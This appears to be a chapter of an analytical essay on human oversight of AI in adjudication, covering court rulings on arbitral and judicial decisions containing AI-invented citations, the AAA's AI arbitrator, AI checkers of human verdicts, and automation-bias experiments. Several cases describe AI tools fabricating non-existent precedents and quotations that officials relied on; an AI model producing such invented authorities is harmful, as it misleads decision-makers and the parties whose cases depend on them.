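A Quebec Superior Court judge faced that problem in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026). The Osman health centre, which houses adults who need care, had agreed in 2019 to keep places available for a Montréal health authority. It claimed about C$1.2 million for almost three years in which it said the authority had paid nothing. The governing agreement gave Osman or its association, ARIHQ, 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021,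 and the notice went out in August 2024.

The parties chose an arbitrator from a list of ten. In July 2025 he held a half-day hearing only on whether the claim was too late. He dismissed the claim a month later. Osman and ARIHQ asked the Superior Court to annul the award. They argued that a contract can't shorten the three years the law allows for such claims, and that the arbitrator had handed part of his decision to generative AI.

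Justice Martin Sheehan rejected the argument about the deadline. A court that reviews an arbitral award in Québec cannot re-examine the merits, so even an error of law would not have been enough. The arbitrator's conclusion may well have been right anyway, since Québec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice clause in a construction contract.

Sheehan agreed with the health authority that using AI is not a ground for annulment under Québec's procedural code. Failure to follow the agreed arbitral procedure is a ground, but only if the breach is serious enough to call the integrity of the process into question. The court then weighs the nature of the breach and its effect on the award, and disregards breaches of formalities that could not have changed anything.

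Sheehan reasoned that writing the award was part of the procedure because parties who choose an arbitrator can expect that arbitrator to decide. Writing reasons is part of deciding, because trying to justify a first impression often reveals that it was wrong. The arbitrator also has to keep his deliberations secret, so that the award reflects only his opinion. Arbitrators may still use researchers, clerks, translation and citation tools, and the parties' own notes, provided they remain responsible for the writing. Sheehan tied this to the maxim "he who decides must hear", which also gives Joan a claim on the attention of whoever decides her case.

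The evidence was in the footnotes, where the arbitrator quoted an article that nobody could find, attributed to a named legal scholar. He relied on three court decisions that didn't exist, and their reference numbers led to unrelated cases. He also cited a nonexistent arbitration award as approving a 30-day contractual time limit, when the nearest real decision concerned a limit in the labour code. These were the only authorities behind his own reasoning, as the others appeared in his summary of the parties' arguments.

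The health authority objected that there was no expert evidence of AI use. Sheehan replied that the standard of proof in civil cases is the balance of probabilities and that anyone could look up the references. He concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result. A party could reasonably think that checking the sources would have led the arbitrator to reconsider, so the breach had probably affected the outcome. Sheehan annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

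The authority had also relied on Federal Court rulings about Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that Canadian immigration officers use to view applications. Sheehan pointed out that the challenges in those cases failed because the evidence showed that an officer had decided. The immigration department described Chinook as a display tool that does not assess anything, and stated that officers always examine everything an applicant submits. An office whose software does assess claims cannot use that defence and will need its own evidence of what its officials did.

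The judgment is weakest where it infers delegation from invented sources. An arbitrator might reach his own conclusion after the hearing and then carelessly ask a chatbot for authorities to support it. His award would be bad, but he would have made the decision himself. Sheehan answers that reasoning and deciding can't be separated so neatly, which is persuasive for a legal question that depends entirely on authorities. The opposite case is more worrying. An arbitrator who let the software decide and then checked every citation would leave no invented sources for a court to find, so the Québec approach detects only careless delegation.

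Sheehan left open that an award with a few wrong references or minimal use of AI might survive, as might a decision reviewed by a court with wider powers on appeal. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the ruling seems to be the first by a state court to annul an award written by AI. The ground Sheehan used closely matches one in the New York Convention, the treaty under which most countries enforce foreign awards, so courts elsewhere may find the reasoning useful, though it doesn't bind them.

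South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal had ruled years earlier on an arbitrator's use of a human assistant. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls that, as a trainee, he wrote the first draft of an award for the arbitrator he was assisting. The losing party found out from the arbitrator's bill and alleged that the arbitrator had delegated his decision. The court upheld the award because the parties had agreed to an assistant who did substantive work, and the arbitrator had directed and reworked the draft. It held that the question was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". A reviewer who wants to defend an AI-assisted verdict needs to be able to describe their instructions and edits, as that arbitrator could.

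### Johannesburg: errors but no finding about AI

*FJL v TGO* (2026), a case in the High Court of South Africa, began as a dispute between divorced parents over school fees. The father had agreed to pay for private schools, but in November 2025 he asked the court to let him move the two children to a cheaper school. An acting judge, a practising lawyer who sits temporarily, refused and ordered that the children stay. The father sought leave to appeal, which would normally have suspended the order, so the mother asked the judge to enforce it in the meantime. In March 2026 the judge refused leave and granted her request, and the father appealed against the enforcement.

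Shortly before the hearing, the father's lawyers filed a list of about a dozen faults in the acting judge's citations. Some cases had the wrong reference, and some quotations came from other judgments or combined text from two. One case, cited in five paragraphs, did not exist. The mother's lawyers accepted the list, a senior law librarian confirmed it, and both sides agreed that the mother's barrister had supplied none of the faulty references.

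All three appeal judges upheld the enforcement order. Two of them, Justices Wright and Mahosi, considered it correct and declined to "enter the lists about AI". Justice Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately. She thought the most plausible explanation for the non-existent case was an AI hallucination, meaning an invention that looks genuine, but she made no finding that the acting judge had used AI. She considered it improper to question him privately, and due process required a body with disciplinary powers to hear him. She intended to send her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates South African lawyers, for investigation.

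Opperman said that if the reasoning had come from AI and "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have held that the acting judge's court had breached section 34 of the South African Constitution, which guarantees a fair public hearing before a court. Her remarks weren't needed for the result and her colleagues didn't join them, so they are persuasive at most. Milo describes her opinion as the leading judicial discussion in the common law world, which is fair given how few there are.

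Both courts saw invented authorities in a signed text, but the Québec court annulled the award and the Johannesburg court let the order stand, mainly because their powers differed. Sheehan couldn't review the merits, so he could only respond to the defective process by annulling the award or leaving it in place. Opperman could apply the real law to the facts herself, and she did so at length. She found that the father had caused the crisis by stopping the fees while he lived in luxury, and that moving the children would harm them. The parents therefore got a human decision, and the children stayed at their school without a second round of litigation.

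A fresh review by a person with full powers can therefore repair a verdict that nobody properly made. But it happened here because the father could afford senior counsel, and because anyone with a law library could find the faults. Joan's refusal letter would probably cite no cases. If the software had written it and Pryce had signed it without reading it, the letter might contain no trace of that.

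### India's zero tolerance and its draft rules

In *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), the Supreme Court of India took a harder line than either. A company tribunal in Mumbai had relied on six precedents to open insolvency proceedings against a loan guarantor. Three of the citations led to no judgment, and the other three attached invented paragraphs to real judgments. The bank swore that its lawyers had not cited these precedents and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. An appeal tribunal repeated the list without noticing anything wrong.

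India's Supreme Court set aside both rulings in July 2026 and sent the case back without saying who should win. It held that a decision that relies on hallucinated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not they affected the outcome, and that "even an iota" of such material is enough. This is stricter than Québec's test, which depends on how serious the breach was and what difference it made.

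The Indian rule is easy to apply and gives judges a strong reason to check, but it penalizes the winning party for the judge's carelessness. If an Indian tribunal awarded Joan her benefit on sound grounds but added one unnecessary, fictitious precedent, she would lose her verdict and have to start again. The court tried to limit the damage in its own case by asking the tribunal to decide within two weeks, but an ordinary claimant can't count on that. Québec's test seems fairer for benefit claims, provided that the court requires the body that used the fake material to show that it made no difference.

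A month earlier, a committee of the same court had published the Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) for comment by 15 July. The draft defines "human-in-the-loop" as mandatory human review, supervision and verification of AI output, with final authority and responsibility always held by a person. Regulation 20, as quoted in The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026), adds that algorithmic decision-making alone may not produce any judicial outcome, including a finding of fact. Under the draft, AI output is advisory, and an officer who relies on a wrong answer can't use the software's error as an excuse.

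The officer must take reasonable care to verify the output but may skip this by recording reasons in writing. If a judge did that and the output contained an invented precedent, the written reasons would not save the judgment, because the Supreme Court's ruling allows no excuse. A final version should remove this exception, at least for legal authorities.

The draft also prohibits some uses of AI, and no authority may relax these prohibitions. According to the Indian Express' *Inside SC’s proposed regulations for AI use in courts*, they include risk scores for bail and for predicting reoffending, and AI assessments of whether a witness is credible. India would forbid the kind of score that Wisconsin's judges may consult under warnings. Courts would also have to tell the parties when AI had materially assisted the court. The rules would bind each court only from the date its chief justice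 sets, so they could take effect at different times. Gujarat's High Court already has its own policy, adopted in April, which keeps AI out of judges' decisions, reasoning and interpretation altogether, according to LiveLaw's *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making*.

Some courts that have no AI rules of their own use guidance written elsewhere. South Africa's judiciary is still drafting an AI policy, and Opperman reports that her division refers acting judges to the UK's judicial guidance and to UNESCO's guidelines for courts, published in December 2025. Neither document binds South African courts. The UK guidance allows supervised use of AI but holds judges personally responsible for everything issued in their name.

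### Proving that a person decided

The SCHUFA and ARIHQ cases suggest how to examine a process such as Joan's. A reviewer can work backwards from the verdict to the earliest point at which the outcome was, in practice, settled. If a rating of "probably ineligible" almost always ends in refusal, that point may come before Pryce opens the file, and his signature doesn't change that. The reviewer can then look for evidence of Pryce's own work. A timestamp shows that he opened the file, but not that he thought about it. A note that he read the mother's letter, deducted 5,000 and arrived at 7,400 is much better evidence, and would be just as useful if he had agreed with the software.

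A reviewer's written reasons are limited proof that the reviewer considered the case, because software can write them too. If the same tool drafts both the refusal and the reviewer's reasons, those reasons can't show that a person considered anything. The office should therefore also keep the AI draft with the final version and log which documents the reviewer opened.

The legal requirements also depend on the kind of body making the decision. In many cases a UK agency can satisfy Articles 22A to 22D without involving a person, while an arbitrator in Québec must decide personally because the parties chose him. The table compares the main regimes. "Timing" means when the person must act, "information" means what the person must have or consider, and a dash means the rule sets no specific requirement.

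| Regime | Authority | Competence | Timing | Information | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22, with guidelines | Power to change the decision | Enough to change it | Before the decision, or on request where the law allows automation | All relevant data | Degree and stage of human involvement |
| EU: AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Power to disregard, override or reverse output | Training on the system and its limits | While the system is in use | Instructions, and output a person can interpret | System logs, kept for at least six months |
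| UK: Articles 22A to 22D, with the ICO's earlier AI guidance | Power to go against the system | Ability to weigh its output | Before the decision, or on request with safeguards | All input data and other relevant factors | Enough to demonstrate compliance |
| Canada: directive, levels III and IV | Makes the final decision | Training on the system | Before the decision, and at set points on the way | – | Documentation of the system's decisions |
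| Wisconsin: *Loomis* | The judge alone sentences | – | Before sentence | Written warning about the score's limits | Reasons that stand without the score |
| California: SB 1120 | Only the professional may refuse | Licensed, and competent in the clinical issue | Before any refusal, delay or change | Provider's recommendation, clinical history, individual circumstances | Reasons, and the name of the professional responsible |
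| Québec: ARIHQ | The arbitrator the parties chose | – | Before the award | Authorities that the arbitrator has checked | The arbitrator's own reasons |
| India: draft court regulations | The judicial officer decides | Duly appointed judicial officer | Before anyone uses the output | Verified output | Written reasons for any skipped verification |

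## Choosing the AI's role: drafting a verdict or checking a human one

It is easier to prove that a person decided a case if that person decided first. If Pryce, the benefits official, records his award before he sees any AI output, nobody has to work out from his notes whether he thought for himself. This favours having the AI check verdicts rather than draft them. The main attraction of drafting is that it may save time and money, whereas checking adds work to a case.

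### Drafting: an arbitration service for builders

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit arbitration provider, has offered an "AI Arbitrator" since November 2025. It handles two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. According to Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025), the AAA trained the tool on more than 1,500 construction awards, and the restriction to documents excludes cases that depend on a witness's credibility.

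Suppose a roofer claims $30,000 from a builder, who replies that the work was finished late. The roofer pays a fixed $2,500 to file. The builder has ten business days to agree to the process, and if he declines, the case goes to ordinary arbitration. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the roofer then has ten business days to submit his argument and evidence, the builder has ten to answer, and the roofer has ten to reply.

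The software summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties can correct the summaries. It then produces a timeline, a list of key issues and a narrative of the case, and the parties can comment on those too. This chance to correct and comment is the best feature of the design. If Joan, the claimant whose savings looked too high, had seen such a summary, she would have noticed that her mother's letter was missing.

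The software also picks the human arbitrator from the Association's roster. The arbitrator reads the summaries and the parties' comments. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) says the arbitrator also confirms the structure before the software writes its legal analysis. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page says the arbitrator can give feedback on this analysis before the software drafts an award. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it.

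The parties never see the analysis or the draft, so the arbitrator's review is the last real check on the law and the logic. If the software misreports the builder's letter about the delay, either party can catch the mistake, but if it misreads the contract clause on late work, only the arbitrator can. Once the award is out, the arbitrator may correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. A court is unlikely to help, because American courts generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning, as the law professor David Horton explains in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

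The award is also due quickly, five business days after the deadline for the parties' feedback, and the Association extends this only in exceptional circumstances. That is probably enough time to check a good draft against a short case file, but it is tight for an arbitrator who finds the draft wrong and has to write a new award. The 2,500 dollars covers both the Association's fees and the arbitrator's pay. If the arbitrator receives a fixed sum, the additional days spent writing a new award are unpaid.

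Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules*, both parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision". In the version in force at launch (2025), the human's part was "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" that decision. The February 2026 version added "revising as needed", which is an improvement because "validating" describes the job of someone who is expected to agree. In both versions, nothing binds the parties until a person signs, so the process satisfies the looser form of the rule.

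Two arbitration lawyers writing in Law360 (2025) expect some losing parties to challenge awards on the ground that the arbitrator did not really judge the case. Those parties would struggle to find evidence. The parties to a case agree not to call the arbitrator or the Association's staff as witnesses, and the Association releases only case documents that it considers neither privileged nor confidential. A losing party who wanted to compare the draft with the signed award would depend on whether the Association put the draft in either category. American courts have given little guidance. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a claimant alleged that an arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide his case, but a federal court dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction.

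### The Association's figures

The American Arbitration Association claims that its AI arbitrator cuts costs by 35 to 45 per cent and time by 20 to 25 per cent. In October 2025, before the launch, the Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributed much the same figures to "early testing". Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had not issued its first award as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. For at least the first four months after launch, then, there were no finished cases to confirm the test figures.

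They are also hard to reconcile with another of the Association's projections, reported in Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), that a typical case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That would save 40 to 50 per cent, about double the advertised saving. The two figures may start from different baselines, and a buyer should ask whether they do.

None of these numbers measures the quality of the awards. The most useful statistic for judging the confirmation step would be how often arbitrators change the outcome the software proposed, but the Association's descriptions of the tool include neither that rate nor the number of cases. A low rate would be as ambiguous as Pryce's two years of agreement with the score.

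The American Arbitration Association planned to extend the tool to other kinds of dispute during 2026. In July, its *AI Arbitration Explained* still listed only two-party, documents-only construction cases, and Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) described the same scope in September. According to Bloomberg Government, the Association expects the tool to cover consumer and employment disputes eventually.

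AI-drafted verdicts would be much harder to justify in employment disputes. Two building firms can usually both read the AI's summary critically, and each can refuse the process. An employee may have accepted arbitration in a standard contract years before the dispute, and may have no lawyer to notice what the summary leaves out. The employer may also have more chance to practise. In March, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding decision produced by the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator. An employer with hundreds of similar disputes could use such a simulator to learn which arguments and wording do best, while an employee with one dispute could learn much less. This practice would be very valuable if the human arbitrator mostly accepts the AI's drafts.

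### Checking: private advice to conference reviewers

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a large experiment on the checking role at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main conferences on AI research. Volunteer reviewers write criticisms of each submitted paper and score it. The experiment tested a system that read these reviews and suggested improvements.

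The reviewer submitted a review as usual. Within about an hour, a chain of five language-model steps compared it with the paper and posted comments that only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see. The reviewer could revise the review or ignore the comments. The system could not change the review's text or scores, and the conference did not use the comments to decide which papers to accept. This is the strict form of the rule, except that a conference score isn't a verdict on its own.

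The researchers divided the papers at random into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were selected for feedback. Of 44,831 reviews, 18,946 received feedback, and reviewers revised 26.6 per cent of these. In the control group, reviewers revised 9.4 per cent without prompting. The gap slightly overstates the system's effect, because the first percentage excludes 2,692 selected reviews that the system rated good enough to need no feedback, while the second includes similar reviews.

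Reviewers who revised after feedback added 80 words on average. Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of old and new reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the new one 89 per cent of the time. Thakkar and colleagues had picked these pairs from reviewers who adopted most of the advice, so the result shows that the advice was good but not how often reviewers used it. By the study's own automated count, reviewers adopted about 18 per cent of all the suggestions.

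The scores hardly changed. Among reviewers who received feedback, 8.1 per cent edited a score before the authors replied, compared with 7.5 per cent of the control group. The average change in scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. The conference accepted 32.3 per cent of the papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

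This is somewhat reassuring for a designer, because the advice improved people's reasons without noticeably pushing their verdicts up or down. But the system was barely designed to find wrong verdicts. It had no access to the scores, and most of its comments asked reviewers to be more specific. It could also point out that a paper already answered a criticism, much like telling Pryce that he had overlooked a letter. It rarely did so, because its designers wanted it to comment only when it was certain of the mistake and could quote the passage that proved it. It is still unclear how many wrong verdicts a more ambitious checker would find, and how many false alarms it would raise.

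In the study, reviewers who submitted early were more likely to revise than those who submitted near the deadline. They may have been more conscientious, but a request for re-evaluation that arrives minutes before a payment run will probably get little attention. The study also quotes an estimate that 10.6 per cent of reviewers at the previous year's conference had used language models to help with their reviews. The checking role depends on the first verdict being the person's own. If Pryce consults a chatbot before he records his award, his office is running a drafting system without knowing it.

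### Deviation warnings in Chinese courts

A Chinese judge may be less free to ignore an AI's feedback than a conference reviewer, who can disregard a private suggestion without consequences. Some Chinese courts use software that compares a draft judgment with earlier judgments in similar cases and issues a warning if the outcome, such as the length of a prison sentence, is unusual. The aim is reasonable, because people who commit the same offence in the same circumstances should receive similar sentences, and an unusual outcome can be a sign of carelessness or bribery.

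In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued opinions on the use of AI in the courts. Under them, AI must not replace judges, however far the technology advances. Its output may serve only as a reference, the judge remains responsible for the verdict, and users may decline or stop using the AI at any time. This is close to the rule that an AI may only recommend. But the opinions also allow AI output to serve as a reference in the supervision of judges, and they place deviation warnings under judicial management, alongside checks for irregular conduct and corruption.

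A warning that reaches a judge's superiors is very different from a comment that only she can see. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2022 that judges who rejected a recommendation from the court system's software had to explain why in writing for audit. The right to decline assistance, in the opinions issued five months later, may have relaxed this requirement in practice. But that right is a weak protection if the software sends warnings to a judge's supervisor whether or not she wants its help.

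Judges may conform to avoid trouble. Suppose the average sentence in similar cases is 24 months, and the software issues a warning when a sentence differs by more than 6 months. A judge thinks that her defendant deserves 16 months, but if she writes 18, she gets no warning and has nothing to explain. The defendant then serves two extra months, even though no one has overridden her. Her 18-month sentence also enters the database of similar cases. If many judges make the same adjustment, low sentences become rarer in the record, and the next judge who prefers 16 months will look even more unusual.

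A checker that compares a verdict with other verdicts measures how usual it is, and an unusual verdict may be right. It is safer to compare the verdict with the case file. A judge who is told that her sentence is eight months below average may move it towards the average. If she is told instead that her judgment does not mention the psychiatric report, she has a reason to read the report, and she still decides the sentence herself.

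### What football worked out

Football has worked for years on a similar problem, with a human checker. The video assistant referee (VAR) is an official who watches match footage and can advise the referee on the pitch. The International Football Association Board sets out the procedure in the Laws of the Game.

The referee must decide first and may not leave the decision to the video. The video assistant referee may recommend a review only for a clear and obvious error or a serious missed incident, and only in a short list of match-changing situations, such as goals, penalties and straight red cards. Only the referee can start a review, and the referee makes the final decision, often after watching the replay on a pitchside monitor. The original decision stands unless the footage clearly shows it was wrong.

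Most of this would work in a benefits office. Pryce would record a verdict, and the checker would send it back only for something definite, such as a wrong sum or an enclosed document that his reasons don't mention. It would not comment on how much weight he gave to a doctor's opinion. A high threshold keeps requests rare enough for Pryce to take each one seriously, but it also leaves many smaller errors uncorrected. Those are easier to accept in a football match than in someone's rent money, so an office should probably set its threshold lower than football does.

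Football referees who go to the monitor usually change their decision. This may be the intended result of a high threshold for review, since the video assistant referee (VAR) only sends them there for decisions that look plainly wrong. Referees may also find it hard to tell a full stadium that they have looked again and still disagree with their colleague. The rate of changed decisions can't separate these explanations. A benefits office could separate them by occasionally asking officials to re-evaluate randomly chosen verdicts of their own, without saying which requests were random. If an official reversed many of those too, he would be responding to the request rather than to the file.

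For some factual questions, such as whether a player was offside, the referee normally accepts the video officials' finding without watching the replay, so their recommendation is effectively the decision. This is sensible when the fact can be measured and settles the matter. Joan's bank balance of 12,400 can be measured, but it doesn't settle whose money it is. A checker that reported the balance as confidently as an offside finding could mislead Pryce about which question he still had to answer.

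### How a mere request can steer the verdict

A checker with no power over the outcome can still affect it through the work it creates. Suppose Pryce awards Joan the benefit and the checker flags that her bank statement shows savings above the limit. Pryce can press "revise" and switch the award to a refusal in a minute, or press "keep" and spend a quarter of an hour writing a justification for his supervisor. With eight such flags a day, keeping all his verdicts would take him two hours.

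Pryce will probably write the justification for Joan, because the letter makes him sure. He is less likely to write it for a claimant about whom he is only fairly sure, so the software's recommendation now tends to prevail in the doubtful cases, where his judgment was supposed to count. The record will still look excellent, because it will show that a person decided, received a recommendation, reconsidered and changed his mind.

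The office can ask an official for the same short note whether he rejects a warning or accepts it, so that changing a verdict takes as much thought as keeping it. It is fair to require reasons for a rejection, because an official who dismisses every warning unread is as careless as one who approves every draft, and his reasons would help the office find out whether the checker is any good. The same argument applies to an official who accepts the warning.

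Even with equal paperwork, the checker can bias decisions if it looks at only one kind of verdict. An office that auditors criticise for overpayments might run the checker on awards alone. Every request then pushes towards refusal, and Pryce soon learns that nobody queries a refusal. The office can detect this by counting the requests and changed verdicts in each direction.

When the AI drafts the verdict, disagreeing with it takes more work than agreeing. An arbitrator who agrees with a draft award signs it, while one who disagrees has to write something else, and better forms can't change that. When the AI checks a human verdict, the imbalance comes from the office's own rules about justification and coverage, so the office can remove it by changing those rules.

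### Independence, workload and typical errors

The checking role protects the person's first judgment, but less completely than it seems. After a year, Pryce knows what the software checks for, and he may stop adding up savings himself because he expects it to catch any mistake. If it misses one, the lack of a flag looks like agreement. The typical error in a checking system is therefore one where the person was careless and the software raised no flag. Frequent false alarms lead to the opposite failure, in which Pryce dismisses a good request along with the bad ones.

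When the AI drafts the verdict, the reviewer starts with an answer and reasons for it. The typical error is approving a plausible draft that leaves something out, because the reviewer can easily check what the draft says but has to go to the file to find omissions. Reviewers who only edit drafts may also get too little practice to write a verdict from scratch when a draft is badly wrong.

Drafting saves time only if verifying the draft takes less time than deciding the case. Simple cases may save no time, as with Nevada's unemployment appeals. In a contract claim with 40 pages of documents, a draft can be quick to verify if it links every finding to a page. If the reviewer must read the whole file to know whether the draft is right, it saves little more than the time spent typing.

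An AI that checks human verdicts saves no time on the first verdict, because the person still does all the old work and must also answer the AI's requests. Any savings come later, from fewer appeals and fewer payments to recover, and they may go to a different budget. This makes the checking role hard to sell to a manager with a backlog.

The office can get some of the benefit of drafting without a draft verdict. Software can index the file, build the timeline and do the sums, and the parties can correct all of it, as in the AAA's process. Pryce would decide from the corrected summary and the original documents, and a checker would then compare his verdict with the file. He would lose the drafted reasons, but he wouldn't see an answer before he had one of his own. The summariser and the checker should not be prone to the same omissions. If a model leaves the letter out of its summary and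 then checks Pryce's verdict against that summary, it will find nothing wrong.

### Which role for which cases

The choice should depend first on how easily reviewers can verify a draft, because they have little option but to trust one that is hard to verify. High stakes strengthen the case for having a person decide without a draft. High volume favours drafting, but only where reviewers can verify quickly. A checker can contribute more when the first human verdicts are less reliable. It could help a great deal by comparing verdicts with files if officials often overlook documents, but if they rarely make mistakes, most of its requests to reconsider a verdict will be false alarms.

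These factors can conflict. Joan's office has a high volume of claims, which favours having the AI draft verdicts, but a wrong refusal could leave her unable to pay the rent, and a reviewer can't verify a draft about her savings without reading her enclosures. In such a case, the office should give the stakes more weight than the volume and try to save time on gathering evidence instead. The table gives a starting point for common combinations.

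| Stakes | Volume | First human verdicts | Verifying an AI draft | Suitable role | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Mostly sound | Hard, because much depends on judgment | Checking, for definite errors only | Sentencing, child custody |
| High | High | Sometimes overlook documents | Requires reading the file | Checking, on awards and refusals alike | Joan's sickness benefit |
| High | Any | Inconsistent | Hard, because much depends on whom to believe | AI organises the file; a second person reviews the verdict | A dismissal for alleged misconduct |
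| Moderate | High | Sound but slow | Quick, with links to a short record | Drafting, after the parties correct the summary | A contract dispute between two firms, on documents |
| Low | High | Sound | Quick, by a fixed formula | Drafting | A refund of a parking charge |
| Low | Low | Any | Any | Neither, because testing would cost more than the AI saves | A dispute over a club membership |

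## What experiments show about people who review AI recommendations

Having Pryce, the benefits official, decide before he sees any AI output is worthwhile only if the AI's recommendation would influence him. Researchers have tested whether recommendations influence reviewers, along with several related assumptions, usually using invented AI advice so they could control which recommendations were wrong. Few of the people they studied do Pryce's job. Most were doctors, paid online participants, or judges using simple risk scores that predate language models, so an office buying an AI drafting tool today should apply the results with some caution.

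### Judging before or after the AI

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 lay people in Spain judged defendants in three criminal cases. For each case, they read seven witness statements that all supported the same conclusion, then rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI also gave a rating, which was right in the first two cases and contradicted the witnesses in the third. About half the participants saw the AI's rating before giving their own, and the rest saw it afterwards.

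In the third case, where the AI's rating was wrong, 66 per cent of the people who judged first gave the rating that the statements supported, compared with 37 per cent of those who saw the AI's rating first. People who judged first did worse on the other two cases, where the AI was right. Of these people, 35 per cent judged both cases correctly, compared with 63 per cent of those who saw the AI's rating first. A second experiment did not reproduce this difference in the cases where the AI was right.

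Judging first helped much less with the final answer. The people who had judged first then saw the AI's rating and could confirm or change it. Only 43 per cent of them ended up with the right answer on the third case, compared with 34 per cent of the other group on the same screen, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the AI's wrong rating, while 58 gave the right one. Since there were only three ratings, the other 67 must have chosen "medium", a compromise between the AI's rating and the seven statements that pointed the other way. An official who can award a reduced rate might compromise in the same way, and an office that counted only outright acceptance of wrong advice would not notice.

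The second experiment tested 260 Spanish speakers from several countries on nine cases with clearer evidence, using a scale from 0 to 100. The AI was wrong in three cases. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, compared with 28 for people who had already seen the AI's rating. But with the AI's rating on the screen, only about 30 per cent of each group judged all three of these cases correctly.

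These results don't refute the strict form of the rule, because the last screen asked participants to confirm or modify the AI's rating, which gave their own earlier judgment no special standing. In the strict form, Pryce's award stands unless he changes it, and a well-designed checker sends him a specific question about the file instead of a competing verdict. The results are a good reason not to respond to his award with only "probably ineligible". Agudo and colleagues suggest that people should decide, that the AI should offer a second opinion, and that another person or a committee should look into any disagreement, though they didn't test that last step.

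In two earlier experiments, people did better when they decided before seeing the AI's advice. Green and Chen asked people to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. The most accurate group predicted, saw the algorithm's estimate and then predicted again. Buçinca and colleagues asked people about the carbohydrates in meals. When the AI's advice was wrong, people who had answered before seeing it did better and followed it less often, although it still influenced them somewhat.

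### Catching wrong recommendations

The most useful measure of a confirmation step is its catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured something very close to it in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with a suggestion from a supposed AI system beside each image. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

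When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20 per cent correctly, moderately experienced ones 25 per cent and very experienced ones 46 per cent.

That comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, so we can't tell from it how well the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. The right suggestions may have raised the 80 per cent figure. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors who use AI, adds that the system was simulated, that it erred far more often than those in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings.

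A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does compare readings with and without AI, by nine readers on 20 brain scans. When the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in only 7 of 30 readings with AI, compared with 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. The groups were tiny, but experience protected readers here as it did in the mammography study, though to a different degree.

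In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online participants checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table, a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and the rules for deciding whether the figure was correct. The researchers scored each person on seven tables, four of which came with a planted error.

Participants caught some kinds of error much more often than others. They caught 82 per cent of the wrongly copied numbers and about 77 per cent of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of the errors that required them to understand and apply the rules. The error in the case of Joan, the claimant whose savings looked too high, is of the last kind. The figure in the draft refusal matches her bank statement, so only a reviewer who knows the rule and reads her letter can find the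 mistake.

Reviewers can also reject good advice because they don't know enough. In one of the tables, the figure attributed to the AI was correct, but recognising this required a technical distinction about purchased electricity, and only 21 per cent of participants handled it correctly.

The time participants spent on a screen was a poor guide to whether they judged it correctly. They averaged 54 seconds on screens with a wrong figure and 55 on screens with a right one, and they were no slower on the screens they judged correctly than on those they got wrong. An office that logs how long Pryce has a file open may catch him approving refusals in four seconds, but it can't infer from a reasonable average time that he is finding the errors.

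Results from child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, are more hopeful. These staff take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether someone should investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20 for the risk of future referrals and of removal from the home. A technical fault then corrupted some of the inputs, in many cases by returning zeros where a family had a history, so staff sometimes saw wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to test whether staff followed those scores, with data on 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool arrived.

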